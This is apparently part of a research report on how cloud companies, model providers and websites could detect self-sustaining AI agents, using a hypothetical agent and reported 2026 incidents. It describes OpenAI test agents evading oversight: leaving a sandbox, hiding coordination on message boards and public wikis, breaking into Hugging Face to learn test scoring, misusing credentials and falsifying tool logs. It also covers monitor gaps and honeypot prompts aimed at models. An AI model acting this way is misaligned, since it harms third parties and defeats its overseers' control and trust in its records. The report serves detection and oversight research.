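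Regulators face a similar problem with developers who split a large training run across several clouds to stay below a reporting threshold. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that such splitting is detectable as long as each company can reliably recognise training on its own GPUs. Each part of the run is still training, so companies have something unusual to report and add up. This method doesn't work well for agents, because each part of an agent population is a handful of small customers running ordinary software.

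The companies would do better by sharing details that copies are likely to have in common, such as identical files or the wallet that paid the bill. Two companies that received USDC from Petrel's address could match the customer accounts in seconds. But cloud companies compete with each other, owe their customers confidentiality, and have little reason to exchange such details about customers who pay on time.

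## What model providers can see in API traffic

A cloud company can tell that Petrel's server contacts a language model 900 times a day, but the model provider can read the calls. Because Petrel's software resends its instructions and recent history with each call, the provider can see what the agent sells, what it plans to buy and perhaps how much money it has left. No other record holder has such direct evidence. The provider still has to find Petrel among a great many customers, many of whom also run automated software.

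### Signs of an agent in the logs

Providers can see some signs of automation without reading any text. Petrel makes about one call a minute between 07:10 and 23:00, seven days a week. A person might keep those hours, but wouldn't type a question every minute, every day. However, timing, like payments, doesn't distinguish agents from other software.

The format of the calls is more informative. The customer's software labels each part of the text as the developer's instructions, a message from the user, an earlier reply from the model or the output of a tool, so a provider can count how many steps the model has taken since a user last wrote anything. A programmer using a coding agent occasionally returns to read the result and ask for something else, but Petrel's owner never does. However, the customer's software can also label automatic text, such as a scheduled reminder to continue, as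 a user message. The reminders would then appear in the log as frequent, identical messages from a user.

Petrel also buys $12.50 of credit every morning and uses it up by night, while a company would more often leave a card on file. Small daily top-ups from a crypto wallet could mean that the customer is spending what it earned the day before, or that a hobbyist has set a strict budget.

The most specific sign is text about earning money or staying in operation. If Petrel is instructed to keep its costs below its revenue, and its history includes its wallet balance, the provider has evidence on both parts of the definition of a self-sustaining agent. But people also write such instructions for novels, simulations and tests, and an agent told to earn money may not earn any. Bottleneck Labs told seven models to make money, and none did. If ordinary code in Petrel's software pays its bills,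 its prompts might never mention money. A provider also can't verify a balance in a prompt, so it would need records from the blockchain or the brokers to confirm the income.

### Linking accounts that belong together

If each copy of an agent opens its own account, the accounts may still share a payment card or wallet, a network address or sign-up details. They probably also share instructions, which take little compute to compare. The provider can compute a hash of each customer's instructions, a short fingerprint that is identical for identical texts, and look for hashes that recur across accounts. Even a small edit changes the hash, so the provider would also need to measure how similar two texts are.

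If Petrel started nine copies, all ten accounts would send nearly the same instructions about port arrivals. But so would strangers who had installed the same free agent software. To tell these cases apart, the provider has to ignore the text that came with the software and compare the rest, such as wallet addresses and customer lists.

Investigators can also link accounts by their users' methods and aims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes several clusters of activity by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The affiliates used different tools and seemed unconnected, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they were part of one operation. This would work less well for agents like Petrel, because many unrelated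 small firms sell data in similar ways and with the same aim.

### How providers have found automated misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as ways it finds misuse. Some cases therefore start with outside information, even though Anthropic has the logs.

The fullest data come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on its activity in the chat service, in the coding agent Claude Code and through the API. Four in five had misused Claude Code, so using an agent did not distinguish an account from most of the others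 in the group.

The number of attack techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk score, and which techniques it used mattered more. The 54 accounts that used the model to move between machines inside a victim's network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Neither measure fully explains why the account behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 got the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, while the median account used 16 and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The campaign stood out because the model carried out long series of steps and chose what to probe next, while people set the direction and made a few important decisions. The catalogue has no entry for this way of working. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is developing signals for "multistep autonomous execution", which is close to what a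 search for self-sustaining agents would need.

Automated operations have since become common among the cases that Anthropic reports. AI executed or directed most of the cyber operations in the September 2026 report. In one, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. But the report covers seven areas of harm, from cyberattacks to weapons development, and an agent that merely pays its own bills fits none of them. If the new signals flagged Petrel, an investigator would probably see that it wasn't attacking anyone and close the case.

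The reports are good evidence that a provider can find automated activity, but they describe only the accounts the provider caught, so they can't show how much it misses. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail about them. The share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

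### Stolen keys and resold access

An API key works for anyone who has a copy of it. Anthropic reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Those calls appeared in the provider's billing records under the account of the victim, a legitimate company customer. An agent population that doubles every month would grow by about 60% in three weeks.

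Other users buy access from someone who has no right to sell it. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about attackers who use AI agents in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen these attacks increase since September. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It added that the attacks are noisy and therefore easy for the targeted organisations to detect, but that future tools may be quieter. These organisations can notice an intrusion without knowing whose model is behind it.

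Resellers can make a provider's count of agents too low or too high. A reseller that sends all its customers' calls through one account makes a hundred agents look like one customer, while spreading the calls over a hundred stolen keys makes one agent look like a hundred users. Billing data can't correct either error, but the text of the calls might. Each call repeats the agent's recent history, so a provider could match that history with an earlier call made under a different key. This would require comparing the contents of different customers' messages, which is far more intrusive than comparing their billing data.

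### The Hugging Face incident as a test

OpenAI faced none of these problems in July 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so the company knew whose they were and had their instructions, actions and written reasoning.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a known weakness in software. 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and many of the tasks are probably impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but some left messages for each other on an internal server, got online and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

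Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators used AI agents to search and summarise this material, and checked what they could by hand. METR reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

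The count is therefore fairly reliable, but the account of the agents' motives is less so. The AI agents that did the analysis made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. These analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

The work also used about $400,000 of model credit, or around $300 per transcript, not much less than the $375 that Petrel spends on its model in a month. A provider couldn't afford to examine every customer this thoroughly, but a simple automated screen would cost much less.

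Even complete logs may contain false entries. METR found that agents falsified some records of their tool use in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. The two reports may be referring to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy. A provider can be even less sure that its logs of an outside customer's traffic are accurate, because the customer's software usually runs the tools and reports the results.

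### Who noticed what, and when

The table follows the dates in OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used a message board and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team | No effective response; leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's internal network | A security monitoring tool | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and the board, but advised that the run need not stop |
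| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the server that held the board | OpenAI's monitoring systems | Staff rebuilt the server, which erased the board; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board | Nobody at the time | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents misused credentials inside OpenAI | A security monitoring tool | OpenAI began to stop the tests |
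| 20 July | Investigators compared stolen credentials | Both companies | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the staff may have taken the scan for an overeager attempt at the task. On 5 July, responders found evidence of a serious break-in and repaired the server, but their leaders did not yet understand that agents were cooperating. Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the board and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests.

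The alerts came from ordinary security tools that watch networks and credentials. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely monitoring agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring" (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is probably optimistic because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and expanding its monitoring. An earlier alert would also have helped little if staff had again decided to let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the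 alarm is false.

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, without access to the agents' reasoning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system in which a language model sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of days. But it couldn't tell which model the attacking agents ran on, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

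OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had left on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Until then, Hugging Face knew about the break-in, but OpenAI had the logs of the agents responsible.

Customers' agents normally run under safeguards that these tests lacked, and OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged the dangerous requests. This is somewhat reassuring about agents that hack, but it matters less for Petrel, because its requests to sort arrival times contain nothing for the safeguards to flag.

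### Open-weight models and several providers

An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own rented machine leaves no record with any model provider. For now, the cost of a GPU discourages small agents like Petrel from doing this. As smaller open-weight models improve, more agents will be able to work on cheaper hardware. A provider's count of agents might then fall while the total number rises.

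Agents can also divide their calls between providers. Suppose Petrel sent a third of its work to each of three companies, so that each logged 300 calls a day. Their combined total would include Petrel three times if each company counted it as an agent, and not at all if each looked only at customers who made more than 500 calls a day. If Petrel left one company for another, the first would see its calls stop, just as it would if Petrel had gone out of business. The companies could compare fingerprints of their customers' instructions, but they would have to agree on a method and on which customers to include.

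### What providers publish, and what they could add

Providers could publish aggregate figures without naming anyone. One useful figure would be the number of customers whose sessions ran for 30 days with frequent tool use and no sign of a person, after merging linked accounts. Most of these would be ordinary business software. To estimate how many were self-sustaining agents, a provider could examine a random sample, perhaps with methods that summarise conversations without showing them to staff. If it had 50,000 such customers and found five apparently self-sustaining agents in a sample of 500, its best estimate would be 500 agents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 160 to 1,160. It would also have to report changes to its detection methods, since better detection can raise the count even when the population has not grown.

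No major provider appears to publish a regular count of long-running unattended sessions. Anthropic publishes half-yearly reports on government requests for data and separate threat reports on selected cases. OpenAI has published a detailed history of one incident. The nearest substitute for such a count is Guru and colleagues' analysis of 832 accounts, which covers only users Anthropic had already banned.

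## Telling agents from people and scripts in web traffic

Petrel could switch model providers or run its own model, but it would still have to read the port websites. It fetches 2,000 pages from them every morning, and each fetch adds a line to a log that someone else keeps. Website owners and the companies that carry their traffic have long tried to tell programs from people, mainly to stop fraud and unwanted copying. Finding agents also requires telling programs controlled by a language model from ordinary scripts, which is a newer and harder problem.

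### What one visit reveals

A website first receives the visitor's network address. Public databases list which company runs each block of addresses, so the site can usually distinguish a home connection from a rented server. Petrel runs on a rented server, so a site could flag it as a probable program before serving it a page.

The way a visitor's software opens an encrypted connection also helps identify it. The software first sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods it supports, and Chrome's list differs from a simple download tool's. Site operators condense the list into a short code, called a TLS fingerprint after the encryption protocol, and compare it with the codes of known programs.

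Many pages also contain JavaScript, code that the visitor's browser runs. It can read properties such as the screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores, and record mouse movements, keystrokes and scrolling. The server's log shows the order in which the visitor opened pages and the time between them.

The address, connection and browser properties are much less useful for detecting an agent that drives a real browser on its user's own computer, because the visit comes from a home address and has a genuine Chrome fingerprint. Agents that run on a company's servers are easier to spot, though not always by address. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that two cloud-based agents each reached its test sites through more than 30 networks, almost entirely over home connections.

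An agent can also visit a site through someone else's service. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 30,000 page scans that agents may have requested, found in the public records of a web security service. The scanned sites would normally have logged the service's address instead of the agents'.

### Three tests on purpose-built websites

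Three research groups built websites that record everything about a visit, sent agents to them, and trained classifiers to name the visitor.

In January and February 2026, Fayolle and colleagues collected 1,383 visits from twelve tools, six of them language-model agents. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran six agents 30 times each through seven pages and compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents, with 1,000 runs each, and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum. Their results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with 1 as a perfect score.

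| Evidence used | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) | Kang and colleagues (accuracy) | Wang and colleagues (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% | – | – |
| Encrypted connection | 45.4% | 76.7% | – |
| Request headers | – | 82.0% | – |
| Browser properties | 93.1% | – | 0.82 |
| Timing of requests | – | 85.7% | – |
| Mouse, typing and scrolling | – | 100% | 0.999 |
| Everything combined | 99.3% | 100% | 1.000 |

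The low figures count mistaking one agent for another as an error, even if the classifier correctly recognised that no person was present, so they are not detection rates. In Kang and colleagues' test, the classifier never identified Google's Gemini agent from its encrypted connection, because the agent's fingerprint was nearly the same as those of Claude and ChatGPT.

Behaviour separates agents from people well because current agents make little effort to imitate them. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers left a continuous path. Some agents pasted whole sentences into a form, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. ChatGPT's agent pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut even when its browser reported it was running on a Mac. An agent's choice of pages can also help identify it.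 Four of Kang and colleagues' six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, perhaps because they planned the whole route at the start and then dropped the end of it.

The near-perfect scores would probably fall on the open web. All 30 people in Kang and colleagues' study used the researchers' laptop, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that laptop. When the researchers removed the features most likely to identify a particular machine, the F1 score for recognising people from the encrypted connection fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Fayolle and colleagues' human visits came from just two laptops. When Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on a task absent from its training data, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties brought it back above 0.93, but these came from the same test machines. None of the three groups tested an agent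 that was absent from the training data, although an observer would have to detect new agents too.

Ordinary defences did worse than the research classifiers. In Fayolle and colleagues' study, the agents OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past every defence, including CAPTCHAs, when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for more than a fifth of all websites, offers free tools against AI bots, but in Wang and colleagues' test they fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identifies itself. The test did not include Cloudflare's paid service.

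Many websites hardly check whether a visitor is a bot. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that 65.3% of 21,491 popular sites let in all ten of DataDome's test bots. DataDome sells bot protection, so it benefits from an alarming figure, but its test is simple.

### Scripts that drive the same browser

Detectors need to tell agents from scripts as well as from people. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, detectors that sorted sessions only into "person" and "bot" often mistook agents for people. The study also recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a browser automation program. When the detectors were retrained with "agent" as a third category, they missed no agents.

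*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* also reports, discouragingly, that this success depended on Playwright, which clicks and scrolls without the stream of small signals that a physical mouse produces. The researchers had expected to detect agents by their pauses while the model was running, and designed several measures to capture those pauses, but the detectors still caught every agent without any of these measures.

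An ordinary script can also use Playwright, and should leave much the same trace. The study can't show whether its detectors would tell the two apart, because the researchers generated the bots' behaviour from statistical distributions instead of recording real scripts. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that a website can recognise this kind of automation, but weak evidence that it can recognise a language model.

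Fayolle and colleagues included real scripts, and their classifier separated them from the agents. The classifier could use default settings such as screen size, and a flag that browsers set when they are automated. These settings are specific to a product and can change with the next version.

*Known By Their Actions* (2026) provides some evidence that a classifier can identify which model controls an agent from what the agent does on a web page, even when all the agents use the same browser software and can take the same actions. A similar method might separate models from scripts, but the paper compares models only with each other.

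Petrel would be harder to recognise than any of these agents because it doesn't need a browser. A short program can download port pages without running their JavaScript, so the site receives no browser properties, mouse movements or keystrokes. For the same reason, Kang and colleagues' three conventional crawlers left no behavioural record. Any port that checked would see that Petrel was a program, but couldn't distinguish it from the script that could replace it.

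### Decoys that record their visitors

Website operators can learn more by testing visitors. A honeypot is a decoy system with no real users, so almost anyone who tries to use it is an intruder or a scanner. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes an early one aimed at agents, which the research group Palisade Research put online. It imitated a poorly protected server and included instructions for language models in its replies. Scripts ignore such instructions, but a person might respond to them, though more slowly than a model, so the system also measured response times.

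In about three months, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential agents. That is roughly one agent per million attempts, but it isn't the share of attackers who were agents, because one attacker can make thousands of attempts. The honeypot's dashboard later showed over 16.6 million interactions. The method also misses any agent that ignores the planted instructions, and developers increasingly train models to ignore them, so a count from this kind of honeypot could fall while the number of attacking agents rose.

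*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoy that helps identify the model behind an agent without planted instructions. The decoy offers something an attacker wants, such as a password, but first requires the visitor to do something revealing, such as write a short note about the change it intends to make. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include. From these differences and any model name the visitor gave, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. They also identified the software around the model from four candidates in 92% of runs. When they told agents to give a false name, the writing still helped to identify the model.

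This approach could help separate agents from scripts, since a simple script can't write a sensible note about a task it wasn't programmed for. So far, Pasquini and colleagues have tested it only on agents they ran themselves. They also cite an attacking agent that recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed the signs of a honeypot, compared with 19% without the list.

Several newer honeypots imitate unprotected AI servers, like the decoys that Symantec and Zenity Labs used. In *OllamaDrama* (2026), four decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses over 84 days last summer. In Lenhard's *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (2026), 14 decoys logged 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Both come to roughly a thousand contacts per decoy per day. Only about 6% of Lenhard's addresses sent a request to generate anything, and about three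 quarters of all requests only checked what was available. Lenhard's company sells fraud detection and so may benefit if the threat looks large, but this breakdown makes it look smaller than the total request count does.

Honeypots could give early warning of agents that run on stolen computing, because those agents have to look for machines. Petrel buys the computing it needs, so it would have no reason to visit a honeypot.

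### Signed visits

Companies that run well-behaved agents often want websites to recognise them, and the Web Bot Auth protocol lets the agents prove their identity. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret, and publishes the other at a standard location on its website. The agent signs each request with the secret key and adds three headers containing the signature, a list of what it covers and when it expires, and the location of the public key. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. Noqta, a technology site, gives an example in which the signature also covers the receiving site's name, so nobody could reuse it on another site.

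The protocol is still a draft. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google published the 1 September version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. According to CHEQ, a security vendor, OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs its bots and agents, and Google began signing in June. NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes* adds that Google signs only part of its bot traffic. The explainer *web-bot-auth* lists Cloudflare, AWS and the hosting company Vercel as checking signatures. In the spring, Wang and colleagues named four of their seven agents as not taking part, including OpenAI's own Atlas browser.

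A valid signature proves that the sender holds a company's key. It doesn't prove that a language model made the request, since Google also signs requests from its ordinary crawlers. It also doesn't prove that anyone is supervising the sender. If Petrel's owner set up a key and then disappeared, Petrel could keep signing requests for as long as the owner's website stayed online.

Signing also makes the remaining agents harder to find. Suppose a site has 10,000 visitors a day, of whom 100 are agents, and a detector that catches every agent but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. About half of its 199 alarms are correct. If 90 of the agents start to sign, the site can count those exactly, but among the unsigned visitors the detector now raises ten correct alarms and 99 false ones. The ten are also likely to include the agents an observer most wants to find, because a rogue agent has little reason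 to identify itself. Proof-of-personhood schemes, which let people show that they are human, could reduce the number of unidentified visitors, and so could a rule that all agents must carry identifiers.

### How much traffic comes from agents

Published estimates of agent traffic vary as widely as the x402 totals, and differing definitions again explain much of the variation. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports data from 51Degrees, a company that identifies visitors' devices, and its count of AI bots includes programs that harvest pages for AI companies. Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure for 2025, in which AI bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages.

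Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counts only AI assistants that browse and act on a site for a user. They made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, or about 20,000, while bots made up 44%. Packer sells agent detection and notes that the low figure is an odd headline for such a business, which is a modest reason to trust it. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, separates scraping, fetching, search indexing and browsing. Other publishers would do well to separate them too, because a single "AI traffic" figure can rise when one company decides to collect more training data.

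Growth figures have a similar weakness. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports DataDome's finding that agent traffic rose 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests seen in October by HUMAN Security, which also sells bot detection. Meta's assistant Muse alone sent 59%. When one product sends that much of the traffic, a 41.5% rise may reflect little more than that product's growing popularity.

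These assistants run on accounts that people or companies pay for, so they aren't self-sustaining. Petrel would be among the 44% of visitors that are bots, along with more than four million others, rather than in Packer's 0.2%.

### What a website could learn about Petrel's finances

A port authority that examined its log closely would find that a program on a rented server reads its timetable at six every morning. It could reasonably infer that someone was paying for the server, but it couldn't tell from the log who paid, whether the money came from customers or from an owner, or whether a language model was involved. If the visits stopped, Petrel might have run out of money or found a better source for the timetable.

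The vendor that sells ship positions to Petrel has much better evidence than the port, because it receives payments as well as visits. Its records link Petrel's network address to the wallet that pays $2 each morning. From that wallet's public history, the vendor could class Petrel as a suspected self-sustaining agent. The cloud company could then use the network address to find the matching customer account, which would make the case probable. The port's log could help only if the port authority shared it with one of the two companies, and it has no obvious reason to do so, because Petrel reads public timetables and causes no trouble.

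## How outsiders found OpenAI's agents on public wikis in 2026

Some old wikis publish their edit history and even their visitors' network addresses. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by AI agents found in such records. The agents had been writing since May, mostly on a German-language wiki for programmers that few people still used. They turned out to belong to OpenAI, which had not disclosed their activity. The discovery is the best test so far of whether outsiders can notice a population of agents from public records.

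### Guessing where agents would write

Sydney Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit. After the Hugging Face hack in July, she and three others, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, began searching the internet for traces of other agents. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes their method. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of software an agent with limited web access might be able to write to. Its answer included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. The researchers probed each category with a script and asked Kimi for well-known examples. The software behind the German wiki, DSEwiki, came second in its list of wikis.

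The agents may have found DSEwiki in much the same way. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* argues that each agent looked systematically for a site that would accept its text, and that models trained on similar data try similar sites first. Willison suggests that the agents may instead have learned about this wiki in training. If the commenter is right, an observer can use one language model to predict where another will go, but this method finds agents only on the sites that a model would try early.

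### 18,000 posts and 3,700 names

DSEwiki is 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents were working on a timed research task, usually a series of five questions. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then waited about 43 minutes for the next. OpenAI meant the agents to read the web without posting on it, but they used the wiki to ask each other for answers, pool their results and share ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Von Arx and colleagues couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or a test.

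Published counts of the agents' posts on DSEwiki differ slightly. Reuters' first article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter), reports more than 15,000 edits, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts. The true total is probably higher, because the wiki doesn't reliably keep very short edits and some deleted pages can't be recovered.

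The number of agents is much harder to establish, and the public record is compatible with anything from a few hundred to several thousand. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 distinct names, or about five posts per name. But one agent could have used several names, and several agents could have shared one. METR had transcripts of the agents involved in the Hugging Face hack, so it could attribute over 70,000 messages to roughly 1,200 agents, or about 58 each. If the wiki agents posted at the same rate, there were only about 310 of them. They had a different task, though, and may have posted less, which would mean there were more agents.

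### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

About half of the names the agents used, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to OpenAI, but this is weak evidence because a wiki accepts whatever name a visitor types. The posts appeared at superhuman speed and dealt with the sort of technical questions that AI companies use to train and test models. These details suggest that the posters were AI agents, but they are weaker evidence of who ran them, since any of those companies could have set such questions.

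The agents' network addresses give a little evidence about who ran them. About 98.5% of the addresses belonged to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Azure has many other customers, so an Azure address shows who owns the machine but not who is renting it. The agents also used some addresses from two other cloud services, AWS and DigitalOcean, and from Tor, a network that hides where its users connect from.

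The most convincing evidence came from visits by OpenAI's staff. An address linked to the company first appeared in the wiki's public visitor log on 21 June. The agents had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June. Four days later, 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. Von Arx and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had found the posts and intervened. The timing fits, although the agents could also have stopped because their task had ended. Investigators would rarely have this kind of evidence, since few websites publish their visitors' addresses.

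Nearly all of this evidence came from one wiki, so on its own it would have justified rating the link to OpenAI only as suspected on the scale of suspected, probable and confirmed. Reuters had two anonymous sources familiar with the matter, which arguably made the link probable. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own.

### Who noticed first

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first successful post |
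|---|---|---|
| 11 May | First known attempt by the agents to edit a public wiki | −13 |
| 24 May | First successful post on DSEwiki | 0 |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and starts to delete them as spam | 9 |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week | 23 |
| 21 June | First visit from an address linked to OpenAI | 28 |
| 22 June | The agents stop abruptly | 29 |
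| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits | 38–39 |
| Late August | The researchers find the posts | About 95 |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report | 103 |

The moderator was the fastest, with a detection lag of nine days, but didn't recognise what the posts were. A volunteer who finds strange text on an old wiki will naturally suspect spam, just as Alibaba's engineers first suspected a break-in when their own model was mining cryptocurrency. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator deleted pages one by one every evening for six weeks. On 19 June an agent noticed the deletions and made a backup page. The researchers could still rebuild most of the deleted pages from the edit history.

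OpenAI took at most 28 days to learn of the posts, if someone there learned of them on the day of the first visit, 21 June. The visits don't show how much the visitors understood or whom they told. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said in September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", so the news may have taken a while to reach senior staff. The public learned of it 75 days after the first visit.

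These lags would matter a great deal for a growing population. One that doubled every month would grow by about a quarter in nine days, almost double in 28 days and increase roughly tenfold in 103 days.

Much of the delay in public discovery occurred because nobody was looking. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, 53 days after the first successful post on DSEwiki, and the four researchers began their search after that. They found the posts within about six weeks. The agents had stopped posting nearly two months earlier, so the researchers could find the posts only because the wiki had kept its records. Regular searches, which several LessWrong commenters called for, could shorten the delay considerably and preserve evidence before a site owner deletes it.

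### Finding more sites from names and phrases

Other people used the published posts to search for more. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, was sharing further sites within a few hours. He had given the data to his AI agent and told it to look for the agents' odd names and the phrases they reused. He belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which coordinates its searches on Discord.

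*OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, a second Reuters article by Satter and Seetharaman, compares the findings of six investigators or groups. Many of them searched other sites for text that was identical to text on the German wiki and had appeared at around the same time. Others matched usernames or looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. A long identical passage is strong evidence of a common origin, especially if it dates from before 4 September, because few people knew of the wiki posts before then and could have copied them. A question about cancer in Iowa is much weaker evidence, because a student might ask it too.

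The sites varied widely, but all had kept records that anyone could read, though none had been watching for AI agents. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a high school teacher's chemistry wiki that agents edited almost 30 times from May to July. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa task. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news address, which contained the agents' queries about FBI crime data.

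| Counted by | Sites | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer | At least 10 | 9 September |
| Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI | 18 not previously disclosed | 9 September |
| Von Arx's group | 23 not previously reported | 9 September |
| Swarmchasers | At least 14 | 10 September |

The counts differ partly because the investigators used different methods and partly because "site" has no fixed definition. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer, provides the hosting and software for six of the affected wikis, which could be counted as six sites or as one. A later tally lists 30 sites and 7,203 edits. That is less than half the first report's 18,000 posts, so the tally can't include them all. It must cover other sites or use a stricter rule for what counts as an edit. The two figures can be added to get about 25,000 only if no post appears in both.

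Few of these finds are firmly confirmed. Axios reported that most consist of a handful of posts, that nobody has independently confirmed many of them, and that volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company. Reuters couldn't verify every claim, but everyone it spoke to agreed there were more than ten additional sites. As of 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

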